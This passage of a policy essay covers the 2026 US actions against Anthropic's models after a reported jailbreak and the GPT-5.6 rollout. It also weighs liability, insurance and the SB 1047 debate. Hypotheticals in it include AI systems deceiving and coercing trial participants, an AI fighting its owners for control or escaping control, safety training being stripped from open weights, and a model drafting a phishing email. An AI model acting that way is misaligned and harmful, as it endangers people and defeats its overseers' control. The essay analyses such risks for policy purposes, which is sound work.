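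Free-market critics objected mostly to the process. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) judged the directive against several principles. People should know the rules that bind them, but the public learned of this one from Anthropic. Companies should be able to plan ahead, but almost nobody had expected export controls on a chatbot. Officials should act only with clear authority, but lawyers doubted that laws about sending fixed information to known parties could govern a system that answers strangers' questions. The government should treat like cases alike, but it had sent no such letter to other companies whose models had advanced cyber abilities. Lawfare confirms that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

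R Street Institute added that such controls suit physical goods, which inspectors can count and trace. A user of an online model can hide their location, and an American can forward the model's answers to a foreigner. R Street said the directive imposed the same compulsory approval that the June 2 order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary scheme.

The government retreated within three weeks, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26 and lifting the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. In Anthropic's own tests, every model, including some much weaker than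 Fable, could write the same exploit. If so, the controls were the kind of misdirected effort that 1a3orn predicted, because the government took a useful tool from defenders for weeks and left it with permanent new limits, while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No American government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day, starting with about 20 partners, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback on them. The company released the model to everyone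 on July 9, after further tests at the Commerce Department.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was right about the text of the June 2 order. But OpenAI was deciding whether to comply less than two weeks after a competitor had lost its two best models overnight, which made the request hard to refuse.

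### A licence in disguise

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), which Cato published on July 17, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and worse than a formal one. Londoño also dislikes formal approval, which he expects to lead to capture and political favouritism. But an agency like the FDA has to make technical decisions about specific risks, publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within powers that Congress has defined. The White House had done none of this. Outsiders did not know why the models had been judged too dangerous to release, or why they were then judged safe enough.

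The comparison is convincing on procedure but less so on the amount of harm. GPT-5.6 reached the public thirteen days late and Fable was unavailable for nineteen, while drug companies wait years. A formal agency would routinely cover every frontier model, and Peltzman's finding about missing drugs suggests that its main harm would be models that never get built. Londoño also says that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's case suggests a worse problem, because giving the government access to Fable for weeks before the launch didn't protect the company.

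The episode proves that officials had the opportunity for political favouritism, but it is weaker evidence that they took it than many critics suggest. Anthropic had been quarrelling with the administration for months, and only Anthropic received a compulsory order. But the government then restrained OpenAI as well, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. A real fear of cyberattacks explains both decisions at least as well as favouritism does. Acting quickly and with some secrecy is defensible when publicity could spread a jailbreak, but a government can keep a technique secret and still publish the standard it applies. This one published neither, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for security or to settle a grudge.

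The aftermath also gave new reasons to worry about capture. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it hopes will become the basis of rules for the whole industry. Other developers may join. Still, four of the largest companies in AI were drafting a standard because the government had none, and one of them had supplied the report that led to a competitor's product being taken off the market. This closely fits the pattern Yandle described. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* suggests that the directive may have advanced Anthropic's strategy by setting a precedent for the formal licensing that the essay says the company has always wanted.

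### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

An earlier dispute provides better evidence of political punishment. Anthropic's contract with the military barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those terms. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, the first time an American company had received the designation.

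The sanctions against Anthropic went well beyond the loss of a contract, which a libertarian could hardly object to because buyers are free not to buy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not issued a preliminary injunction. The EFF considers them unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public stand.

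The courts have since divided. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

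The appeals court's reasoning should worry other AI companies as well as Anthropic, because any developer that runs and updates its own models can influence those models. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected speech.

### What a statute could change

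These events are a problem for anyone who opposed an AI statute in order to keep officials out of AI, because officials intervened without one. Several free-market critics drew that conclusion. Frazier and Londoño both asked Congress to pass a framework. Ball called the result an informal licensing regime and used it as part of a case for a narrow state role. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, also condemned the directive as ad hoc. Anthropic itself wants the government to have that power, under a law with a transparent and technically grounded process.

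A new law would not be enough by itself. Export controls and supply-chain designations already rest on statutes, which Congress wrote broadly and for other purposes. If Congress passed a careful AI law but left those powers unchanged, an impatient official could use them instead of the new process. Lawmakers would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model's release, or at least set the same requirements for reasons and appeals whichever power officials use.

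Supporters of regulation treat the capture argument as a reason to design regulation differently. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) agrees that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive, but still calls for enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator. Kokotajlo, who thinks capture is a serious danger, prefers laws that make companies disclose what their most advanced systems can do. Under such laws, officials have no approvals to withhold, and established companies have little to gain by influencing them.

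Detailed rules restrain officials, but they go out of date, as in 1a3orn's story of the checklist, and they give lobbyists specific wording to try to change. Flexible rules last longer but leave more room for favouritism. A compromise would let a company release its model after 30 days unless the agency gave written technical reasons that a judge could review, in private if necessary. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to put Amazon's report before a court in June, and Anthropic could have shown the court older models producing the same code.

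## Liability and insurance instead of advance rules

Many libertarians would rather leave AI harm to the courts than to an agency. Developers could then release what they liked, but they would have to pay for the harm their models caused.

Under a liability system, developers can start work without permission, and lawsuits compensate the people harmed. Developers, who know their models best, decide which precautions are worth the money. Victims usually know what happened to them before any official does, and the economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), counts the use of their knowledge as an advantage of liability over regulation. Courts may also be harder to capture than agencies, because a company can lobby the same agency for years but cannot know which judge and jury will hear its next case.

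### Negligence and strict liability

Under the negligence rule, people who cause harm pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. American law mostly uses negligence and keeps strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to extend strict liability to advanced AI, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*

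Suppose an AI model has a 5 per cent chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. A $10 million filter would cut the chance to 2 per cent, and another $40 million of safeguards would cut it to 1 per cent. The filter is worth buying because it prevents $30 million of expected damage, but the other safeguards are not, because they would prevent only $10 million. A strictly liable company buys the filter to reduce the damages it expects to pay. Under the negligence rule, a company buys it to avoid paying damages at all, provided the court treats the filter as sufficient care.

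The two rules give the company different incentives about whether to run the model at all. Even with the filter, the model does $20 million of expected damage a year. If it brings in $25 million and benefits nobody else, running it loses society $5 million a year. Under strict liability, the company would withdraw the model. Under negligence, it would keep the model and make $15 million, because it has taken enough care and owes the victims nothing.

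In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil describes the same gap in current law. A victim has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count. He argues that courts could treat training unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, or that state legislatures could impose strict liability.

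Under strict liability, a court also needs to know less. It has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was, but not how much care the developer should have taken. That should appeal to Dean Ball, who wrote in Hyperdimensional that he especially despises "judges and juries second-guessing" other people's algorithmic design, and thinks American tort law is heading that way. But a developer has to pay damages even when its design was as safe as anyone could have made it.

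### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they are likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that a frontier developer knows far more about its own model than a regulator does. But the developer's advantage is smaller than in most industries, because developers cannot fully explain how their models work and the government may know more about who is planning an attack. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that regulation can correct for companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands better.

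It is less clear whether liability or regulation costs less to run. Courts cost money only when somebody is hurt, which makes liability cheap for a rare disaster. But when people sue, according to Shavell, the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulating a handful of frontier developers could also be fairly cheap.

Victims are more likely to sue over some kinds of harm than others. Weil expects them to be able to trace many AI harms to a particular system and company, unlike the harms of climate change. That is plausible when a company's own AI agent empties a customer's bank account, but much less so when a criminal downloads a model, runs it at home and then wipes the computer. Courts can make up for harms that go uncompensated by raising damages in the cases victims win. If victims win one case in four, quadrupling the damages restores the company's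 incentive to take care, but only if it can pay them.

A company usually can't pay for all the harm a catastrophe causes, so liability can give it too little reason to prevent one, even if it knows how. This failure can outweigh all of liability's advantages. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while regulators should directly control many serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm.

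### When the damage exceeds the company's value

In Ball's example of a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, Anthropic can lose no more than its value of $800 billion, or 16 per cent of the damage. If the attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected damage is $50 billion a year, of which Anthropic bears $8 billion. A safeguard that costs $10 billion a year and halves the chance of attack would prevent $25 billion of expected damage a year but save Anthropic only $4 billion, so the company would lose money by buying it.

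Ball's conclusion that companies have little incentive to avoid such harms is too strong, since a company facing an expected loss of $8 billion a year should spend a great deal on safety. But once the damage passes $800 billion, the company has no financial reason to care whether it stops at $1 trillion or reaches $5 trillion, so it will neglect measures that limit a disaster already under way.

Victims might not recover even 16 per cent. Much of an AI company's value is the profit investors expect in future, which could vanish if customers left after an attack. The company would then be ruined whatever the courts did, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it little extra reason to avoid disaster.

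Shavell's 1983 model expresses the problem mathematically. A company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society would want it to minimise x + p(x) × h. If victims always sue, Anthropic acts as though the harm were $800 billion. If they sue only half the time, it acts as though the harm were $400 billion, or 8 per cent of the true figure.

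Regulation has a different weakness in the model, because the regulator cannot tell companies apart and so sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell finds that combining liability and regulation is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. Free-market readers should like this result, since it makes liability a reason for lighter rules.

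If companies can pay only a tiny share of the harm, however, none of them does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing. The $5 trillion attack is roughly such a case. But the model assumes that the regulator knows how much each precaution reduces the risk, and nobody knows this well for frontier AI.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI causes a smaller, related harm, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for the larger disaster the company had risked. He imagines an AI that cannot find enough volunteers for a clinical trial it is running, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The AI proved dangerous in a way that society can survive, but the company could not have known beforehand that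 the harm would be so limited.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- N is the expected harm that courts could never make the company pay for, such as extinction.
- C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total harm of the payable kind that the company should have expected.
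- E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury halves the risk, it is 1, and if it cuts the risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

Suppose, as Weil does, that the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected harm from extinction, N, is $80 billion. Suppose also that the company should have expected $400 million of payable harm, and that one patient lost $2 million. That loss is 0.5 per cent of the payable harm, so the patient's award is 0.5 per cent of N, which is also $400 million. The award doubles to $800 million if preventing the injury would have reduced the extinction risk by twice the average amount, and falls to $200 million if it would have reduced the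 risk by half the average.

The last term in the formula is meant to stop developers from saving money by preventing visible accidents while leaving the underlying danger unchanged.

The scheme works only for small risks. At a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, N is $800 billion, Anthropic's entire value in Ball's example. If a single system carried a thousandth of the 5 per cent risk that Aschenbrenner estimated for AI as a whole, N would be $4 trillion. The company could not pay that, so Weil's remedy for unpayable damages can itself produce damages too large to pay.

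Weil's scheme also depends on near misses happening. Suppose the $400 million of expected harm is a one-in-ten chance of a $4 billion accident. For the company's expected payment to equal N, the victims would have to collect ten times N if the accident occurred, which is $800 billion for a one-in-a-million risk. Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if companies expected few warning incidents.

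The legal obstacles are large too. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards should exceed nine times the victim's compensation, but the patient's $400 million would be 200 times the $2 million loss. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to adopt his plan. A statute would also let companies know about their liability in advance, while courts must wait for a case.

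Juries would still have to estimate the chance of extinction. Weil would give them expert estimates based on tests of whether a model could cause a particular disaster and how likely it would be to do so. But a jury that put the chance at one in ten million instead of one in a million would cut the award by 90 per cent. Ball's worry about juries judging design would apply even more strongly, because they would have to judge the odds of something that has never happened.

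### Hanson's foom liability

Robin Hanson's scheme avoids that estimate. He thinks foom, the scenario in which one AI rapidly improves itself and escapes control, is unlikely. But he wants a policy that costs little if he is right and helps a great deal if he is wrong. He expects that for every extreme case there would be many similar failures that stopped short of disaster. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, proposes strict liability for those failures, with damages of

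D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the victims' loss, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above 1. N here is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight: the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole from others, or its owners monitored it negligently.

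If M is $1 million, F is 2, and an AI does $10 million of damage with three of these signs present, the company owes $88 million. With all eight, it owes about $2.8 billion. This steep increase gives developers a strong reason to stay well away from the worst combinations of signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about almost everything related to foom, said of the plan that "if this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping".

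Courts would find it much easier to count warning signs than to estimate the odds of extinction, although they would still have to judge the company's care to decide whether its monitoring was negligent. But the formula gives every sign equal weight, which is a weakness. Many ordinary AI products now act as agents and handle a wide range of tasks, so any serious mistake by such a product could multiply the damages by F². An AI that fights its owners for control is far more alarming, yet that sign would increase the damages no more than either of the other two. The formula doesn't tie M or F to the size of the risk, so a legislature would have to choose them more or less arbitrarily.

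Paying large awards entirely to victims also creates a problem, because a victim who stood to gain $88 million from a $10 million loss might welcome the accident. Hanson later suggested spreading most of the extra money much more widely. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to pay for AI safety work.

### Compulsory insurance

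Both men would require developers to carry liability insurance, to keep companies from taking risks they couldn't pay for. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous capabilities, whether the developer expects them before training or measures them before release. A company could go ahead only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, which would restrain developers who underestimate the danger.

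Mandatory insurance is an advance rule, and it comes close to a private licence. But insurers have better incentives than the FDA. An insurer loses the premium when it turns away a safe customer, while an official rarely suffers for blocking a good product. Insurers also compete, so a customer refused by one can try another.

Insurance helps much less with the largest harms. A June 2023 LessWrong post, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to hold between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover. In Ball's example, adding $100 billion of insurance to Anthropic's $800 billion would raise the share of the damage it could pay from 16 to 18 per cent. If the chance of a claim were 1 per cent a year, the policy would cost at least $1 billion annually, which Anthropic could afford but most start-ups could not.

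The post acknowledges these limits and guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. Its main concern is laboratories that are overconfident about their own safety but would still respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. If countries agreed to adopt the scheme, the post estimates a 10 per cent chance of the intended result, a delay of a year or two with more safety research. It estimates a 55 per cent chance of a leaky ban, in which clever start-ups find ways around the insurance rule, as Uber did with taxi licences.

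Insurers also need to know how careful their customers are. Shavell explains that if insurers can observe a customer's care, they can charge less for safer conduct, which preserves the customer's incentive to be careful. If they can't, full cover would make customers careless, so insurers usually sell only partial cover. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many AI laboratories are too secretive about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who is liable. They propose standards for safety documentation that draw on nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. On this view, even a liability system would need some disclosure before harm occurs.

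The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) takes a narrower approach, recommending strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and expanded punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. It also supports looser liability for technologies that prove safer, perhaps including future driverless cars. It predicts that AI agents and cybersecurity will bring insurers new business as car insurance declines.

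Government could insure what private companies won't. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did something similar for nuclear power, combining compulsory insurance with a cap on the industry's liability. A public insurer for AI could charge each developer a yearly fee for its share of the catastrophic risk. That would replace an unpredictable lawsuit with a known cost and need much less litigation than Weil's plan. But officials would have to set the fee without a market price to refer to, and too low a fee would subsidise the most dangerous models.

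### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Ordinary insurance against human extinction would be very cheap, because nobody would be left to claim. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has therefore proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer that wants to put everyone's lives at risk would pay each person now in exchange for permission to take the risk. Soares compares this to flying planes over people's houses, where airlines could in principle owe each person below a very small sum for the risk of a crash.

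If people value their lives at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million risk costs $10 per person, or $80 billion for the whole world. This is the same as N in Weil's example, but the developer would owe it even if no near miss happened. At a risk of one in a thousand, the bill would be $80 trillion, well over half of a year's world output, so the insurance would amount to a ban for a company that accepted that estimate.

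Soares would let companies borrow against their future success, which opens a loophole. A developer that expected superintelligence to give it a tenth of the universe could pay what it owed by promising people a slightly larger share of the rest. It would then spend nothing today and create the same risk.

The price is hard to set for other reasons. Soares suggests that prediction markets could help estimate the danger, but a trader who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect, and bets on interest rates have the same problem. Some people would refuse any sum, so a rule requiring everyone's agreement would give each of them a veto. If an official set the price instead, the payment would be a tax rather than a trade. A fair price should also account for AI's benefits, since someone with a fatal disease might want the developer to take the risk.

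Soares doubts that the world could organise such a scheme, and he wants states to enforce a shutdown instead. He addresses libertarians who think a shutdown contradicts their principles, arguing that if a factory has to pay for the lead dust it spreads, an AI company should have to pay for the risk it spreads or stop. Whether imposing a risk violates anyone's rights before harm occurs is a separate dispute.

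### Proving cause and suing the makers of open models

A company is normally liable only for harm it caused. Shavell gives the example of a polluting factory in an area where people get cancer. If the factory had to pay for every cancer case, including those with other causes, it might have to close even though it did more good than harm.

Proving cause would be difficult after an AI-assisted attack, because the attacker might have succeeded anyway with another model or a textbook. If a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent, it would be responsible for one successful attack in three. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the victims would recover nothing. If the model raised the chance to 25 per cent, it would be responsible for 60 per cent of successful attacks, and the victims could recover everything. A developer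 would therefore pay too little in some cases and too much in others. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but never adopted it.

Under strict liability, one user's crime could bankrupt a company that publishes an open model, which anyone can download and run. The company cannot see what users do with the model or withdraw it after release. Supporters can reply that victims lose just as much when the model was free.

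The reply leaves out a difference between open and closed models. A company that sells access collects part of the benefit its model creates and can use that money to pay damages. A company that gives its model away collects little or none of the benefit but would owe all the damages, so it would hold back many models that do more good than harm. The negligence rule is therefore fairer to open developers, although it leaves victims uncompensated when the developer was careful.

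Liability can also damage a whole industry. The LessWrong post cites small aircraft as a warning. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, when Congress limited lawsuits over older planes. Manufacturers blamed the cost of insuring against claims, which they paid on safe designs as well as dangerous ones, though fuel prices and the economy also hurt sales.

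### Liability as the main tool or one among several

Supporters of liability disagree about how much it can do. An article in Lawfare describes tort law as "one mechanism, among others" for making AI companies act responsibly. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing law deters very large harms too weakly, but argues that changing its doctrines could fix this. He was due to present liability as the "central pillar of AI governance" in a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School.

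Outside experts have been less enthusiastic about almost every option. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar 2026) reports a RAND study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In January and February 2025, 24 American specialists assessed 11 categories of law and policy over three rounds. They thought most were of uncertain value and feasibility, and they became more doubtful about feasibility as the study went on.

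The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. Romanosky and colleagues do not name liability among either the most or the least promising. The results therefore support free-market doubts about heavy regulation, but not the argument for replacing it with lawsuits.

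The rankings also mix what would work with what the experts thought could happen politically, and they predate the federal interventions of 2026. One of the improvements RAND suggests would reduce liability by creating legal safe harbours that protect researchers from lawsuits for finding dangerous flaws in AI models.

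## The free-market case against California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions before any harm occurred, and to pay penalties and damages if they were careless and a disaster followed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and free-market writers attacked it within days. Legislators amended it heavily before passing it at the end of August, so several of the best-known objections concern clauses that were not in the final bill.

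### What the bill required and how it changed

The first version of SB 1047, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It also covered models that performed about as well with less computing.

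Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable a disaster that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The listed disasters were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting criminally on its own, and anything comparably grave. If the developer could exclude this capability, it certified so under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it could still train the model in most cases, but first had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down.

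The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the $500 million figure and changed most of the rest:

| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Main duty | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt the full set of safeguards | Take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
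| Outside guidance | Implement all of it | Consider it |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| Shutdown | Copies in a person's custody, control or possession | Copies the developer controls |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Fines | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% for later violations | The same shares of computing cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

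The August text also required developers to publish redacted safety plans, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It protected whistleblowers and required large data centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Many of the last changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

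### Objections that the amendments met

Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, published the most influential early attack on the bill in its first week, *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in Hyperdimensional. He argued that a developer who mistakenly certified a model as safe would be guilty of a felony. Brian Chau made the same argument on his blog, From the New World, and cited a legislative estimate that the perjury clause would add hundreds of thousands of dollars to county jail spending.

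But perjury means knowingly making a false statement. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that an honest mistake does not qualify and that perjury is rarely prosecuted. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that he certifies medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and doesn't go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong. By March the bill also protected developers who made a good-faith error, reported it promptly and stopped running the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Ball himself wondered, in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, how an uncertain claim about the future could be knowingly false, but chose to read the bill as written. The critics had misread the law of perjury. Legislators later deleted the clause,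 which removed the critics' remaining worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse it.

Ball was right that the February clause on similar performance would have covered a start-up because it had found a cheap way to match the leaders. He cited Mistral, a French company that he thought had fewer than 50 employees. Chau added that as computing became cheaper, more companies would cross the 10^26 threshold each year. The $100 million minimum for training costs addressed both objections, because a company that spent $5 million on training would have no duties under the bill's safety rules, however good its model was.

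Some critics argued as if the bill's $100 million minimum did not exist. In *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the R Street Institute and seven other groups warned that a state agency could redefine which models the bill covered. From 2027 the agency could change the threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the $100 million minimum, which rose only with inflation. Since 10^26 operations would soon cost less than that, in practice the agency could only exempt models. Another R Street piece, *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, described a regime of "requiring permission from the state at every turn", but no version of the bill made developers wait for official approval.

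The complaint about the shutdown rule was partly fair. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the rule would destroy open models because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The February text mentioned only copies in a person's custody, control or possession, and Wiener's office told the magazine Asterisk that this meant the developer's own copies. But Brookings found that a June amendment made this unclear by applying the rule to "a covered model" without qualification. The August text resolved this by adding "controlled by a developer".

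### The wastewater plant and the phishing email

Ball imagines a hacker with poor English who wants to break into a wastewater plant. The hacker tells a language model that he is the plant's IT director and needs all employees to reset their passwords, and the model writes a polished email. He then adds a malicious link, forges the sender's address and steals the passwords. Ball had GPT-4 write such an email, and asked how any developer could rule out such misuse when the request looks innocent and the outcome depends on the plant's own security. In a newspaper version quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, he compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers used a Mustang.

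The email was a poor test of the bill, even in February. A hazardous capability had to make a disaster much easier than it would be without a covered model, and Ball had obtained his email from a model that probably fell below the threshold. Alexander still thought the clause should be clearer. The August text required the model to carry out the cyberattack itself or give "precise instructions" for it, and a request to reset passwords hardly does either. It also excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that users could trick nearly any model into giving precise instructions, depending on how a court defined the phrase. That is true, but the exclusion for public information would have covered much of what those models could provide in 2024.

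The example is more useful for working out when a developer should be held responsible for a user's crime. In *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a hypothetical case at the other extreme. A company's own tests show that its model can design a pandemic for anyone who asks. The company trains the model to refuse, then publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model), knowing that anyone can undo that training with a day of computing. Someone does so and publishes the result, and another person uses it to kill ten million people. Aaronson says that only the killer is a murderer, but that the company and the person who undid the training are guilty of something like reckless endangerment.

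The two cases differ in how much the model contributed and in what the developer knew and could have done. The hacker could have had a fluent friend write his email, and the developer had no way to tell his request from a real IT director's. In Aaronson's case, the company knowingly supplied the one thing the killer lacked, and it could have kept the weights private.

Most disputes would fall between these cases. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in the plant's control software and writes the code to exploit it. That is a far larger contribution than an email, but the same ability would help the plant's engineers repair the flaw. The developer could reasonably claim to have been careful if it had tested for this ability and given defenders access first, but not if it had released the model to everyone without testing it.

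A libertarian can accept this standard because it holds a company responsible for its own carelessness, not for everything a criminal does with its product. The August bill came close to this standard, so Ball's comparison to a law making computer manufacturers liable for any major harm done with a 1984 Macintosh overstates what the final text required. R Street's coalition wanted the law to punish only the people who misuse AI. That works for ordinary fraud, but a fine won't deter a terrorist who expects to die, and his estate can't compensate a city for the damage.

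### Open models

In his February article, Ball predicted that the bill would effectively outlaw new open models. He later corrected this to new open foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other developers adapt. By August he had narrowed the claim again, to open models at the future frontier of AI.

The objection was correct in that last form. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, a jury might well decide that no careful company would publish it. Alexander conceded that the bill would eventually make such releases impossible unless someone invented safeguards that users could not remove, but he thought this sounded good. Aaronson called the restriction "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect."

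The remaining disagreement is about values and odds rather than what the bill says. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argues in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* that a company that cannot release a model without negligence should not release it. Ball thinks open software has brought so much innovation, competition and security that the state needs strong evidence before it weakens the legal protections developers rely on. He did not think supporters had produced such evidence by 2024.

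Nick Moran, a commenter on Aaronson's post, raised a harder technical problem. The original developer had to guard against other people's modifications, including combinations with outside software that might not exist yet, and Moran could not see how anyone could test for all of them. Mowshowitz answers that the developer owed only reasonable care and was responsible only if its model contributed materially to the harm. That standard excuses developers from testing for modifications they could not have foreseen, but it gives them little protection when someone removes the safeguards, which every developer knows will happen.

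The final text also seems to contain a drafting error. Both sides understood that the original developer remained responsible for modified versions that cost less than $10 million to retrain. Read literally, the definition instead covers retrained copies whose cost "exceeds ten million dollars", which excludes the cheaper modifications in dispute. A court might have corrected the error, but it supports Ball's insistence on reading a bill as written rather than as its supporters describe it.

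### Reasonable care without settled standards

Ball's second lasting complaint was that the bill mandated safety standards that did not exist. Will Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, agreed that experts had reached no consensus on safety protocols and added that "reasonableness" is notoriously hard to define. He quoted a blog commenter who applied a traditional legal test. Under this test, people must take a precaution if

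B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of destroying a world economy worth $100 trillion, the commenter argued, any precaution costing up to $10 trillion would be compulsory.

The arithmetic is right only for a precaution that removes the entire risk. A test that lowered the chance of disaster by 0.001 percentage points would be worth up to $1 billion, but a court would ask for evidence that it reduced the risk by that much. The commenter also admitted that nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone, so real cases would concern smaller disasters.

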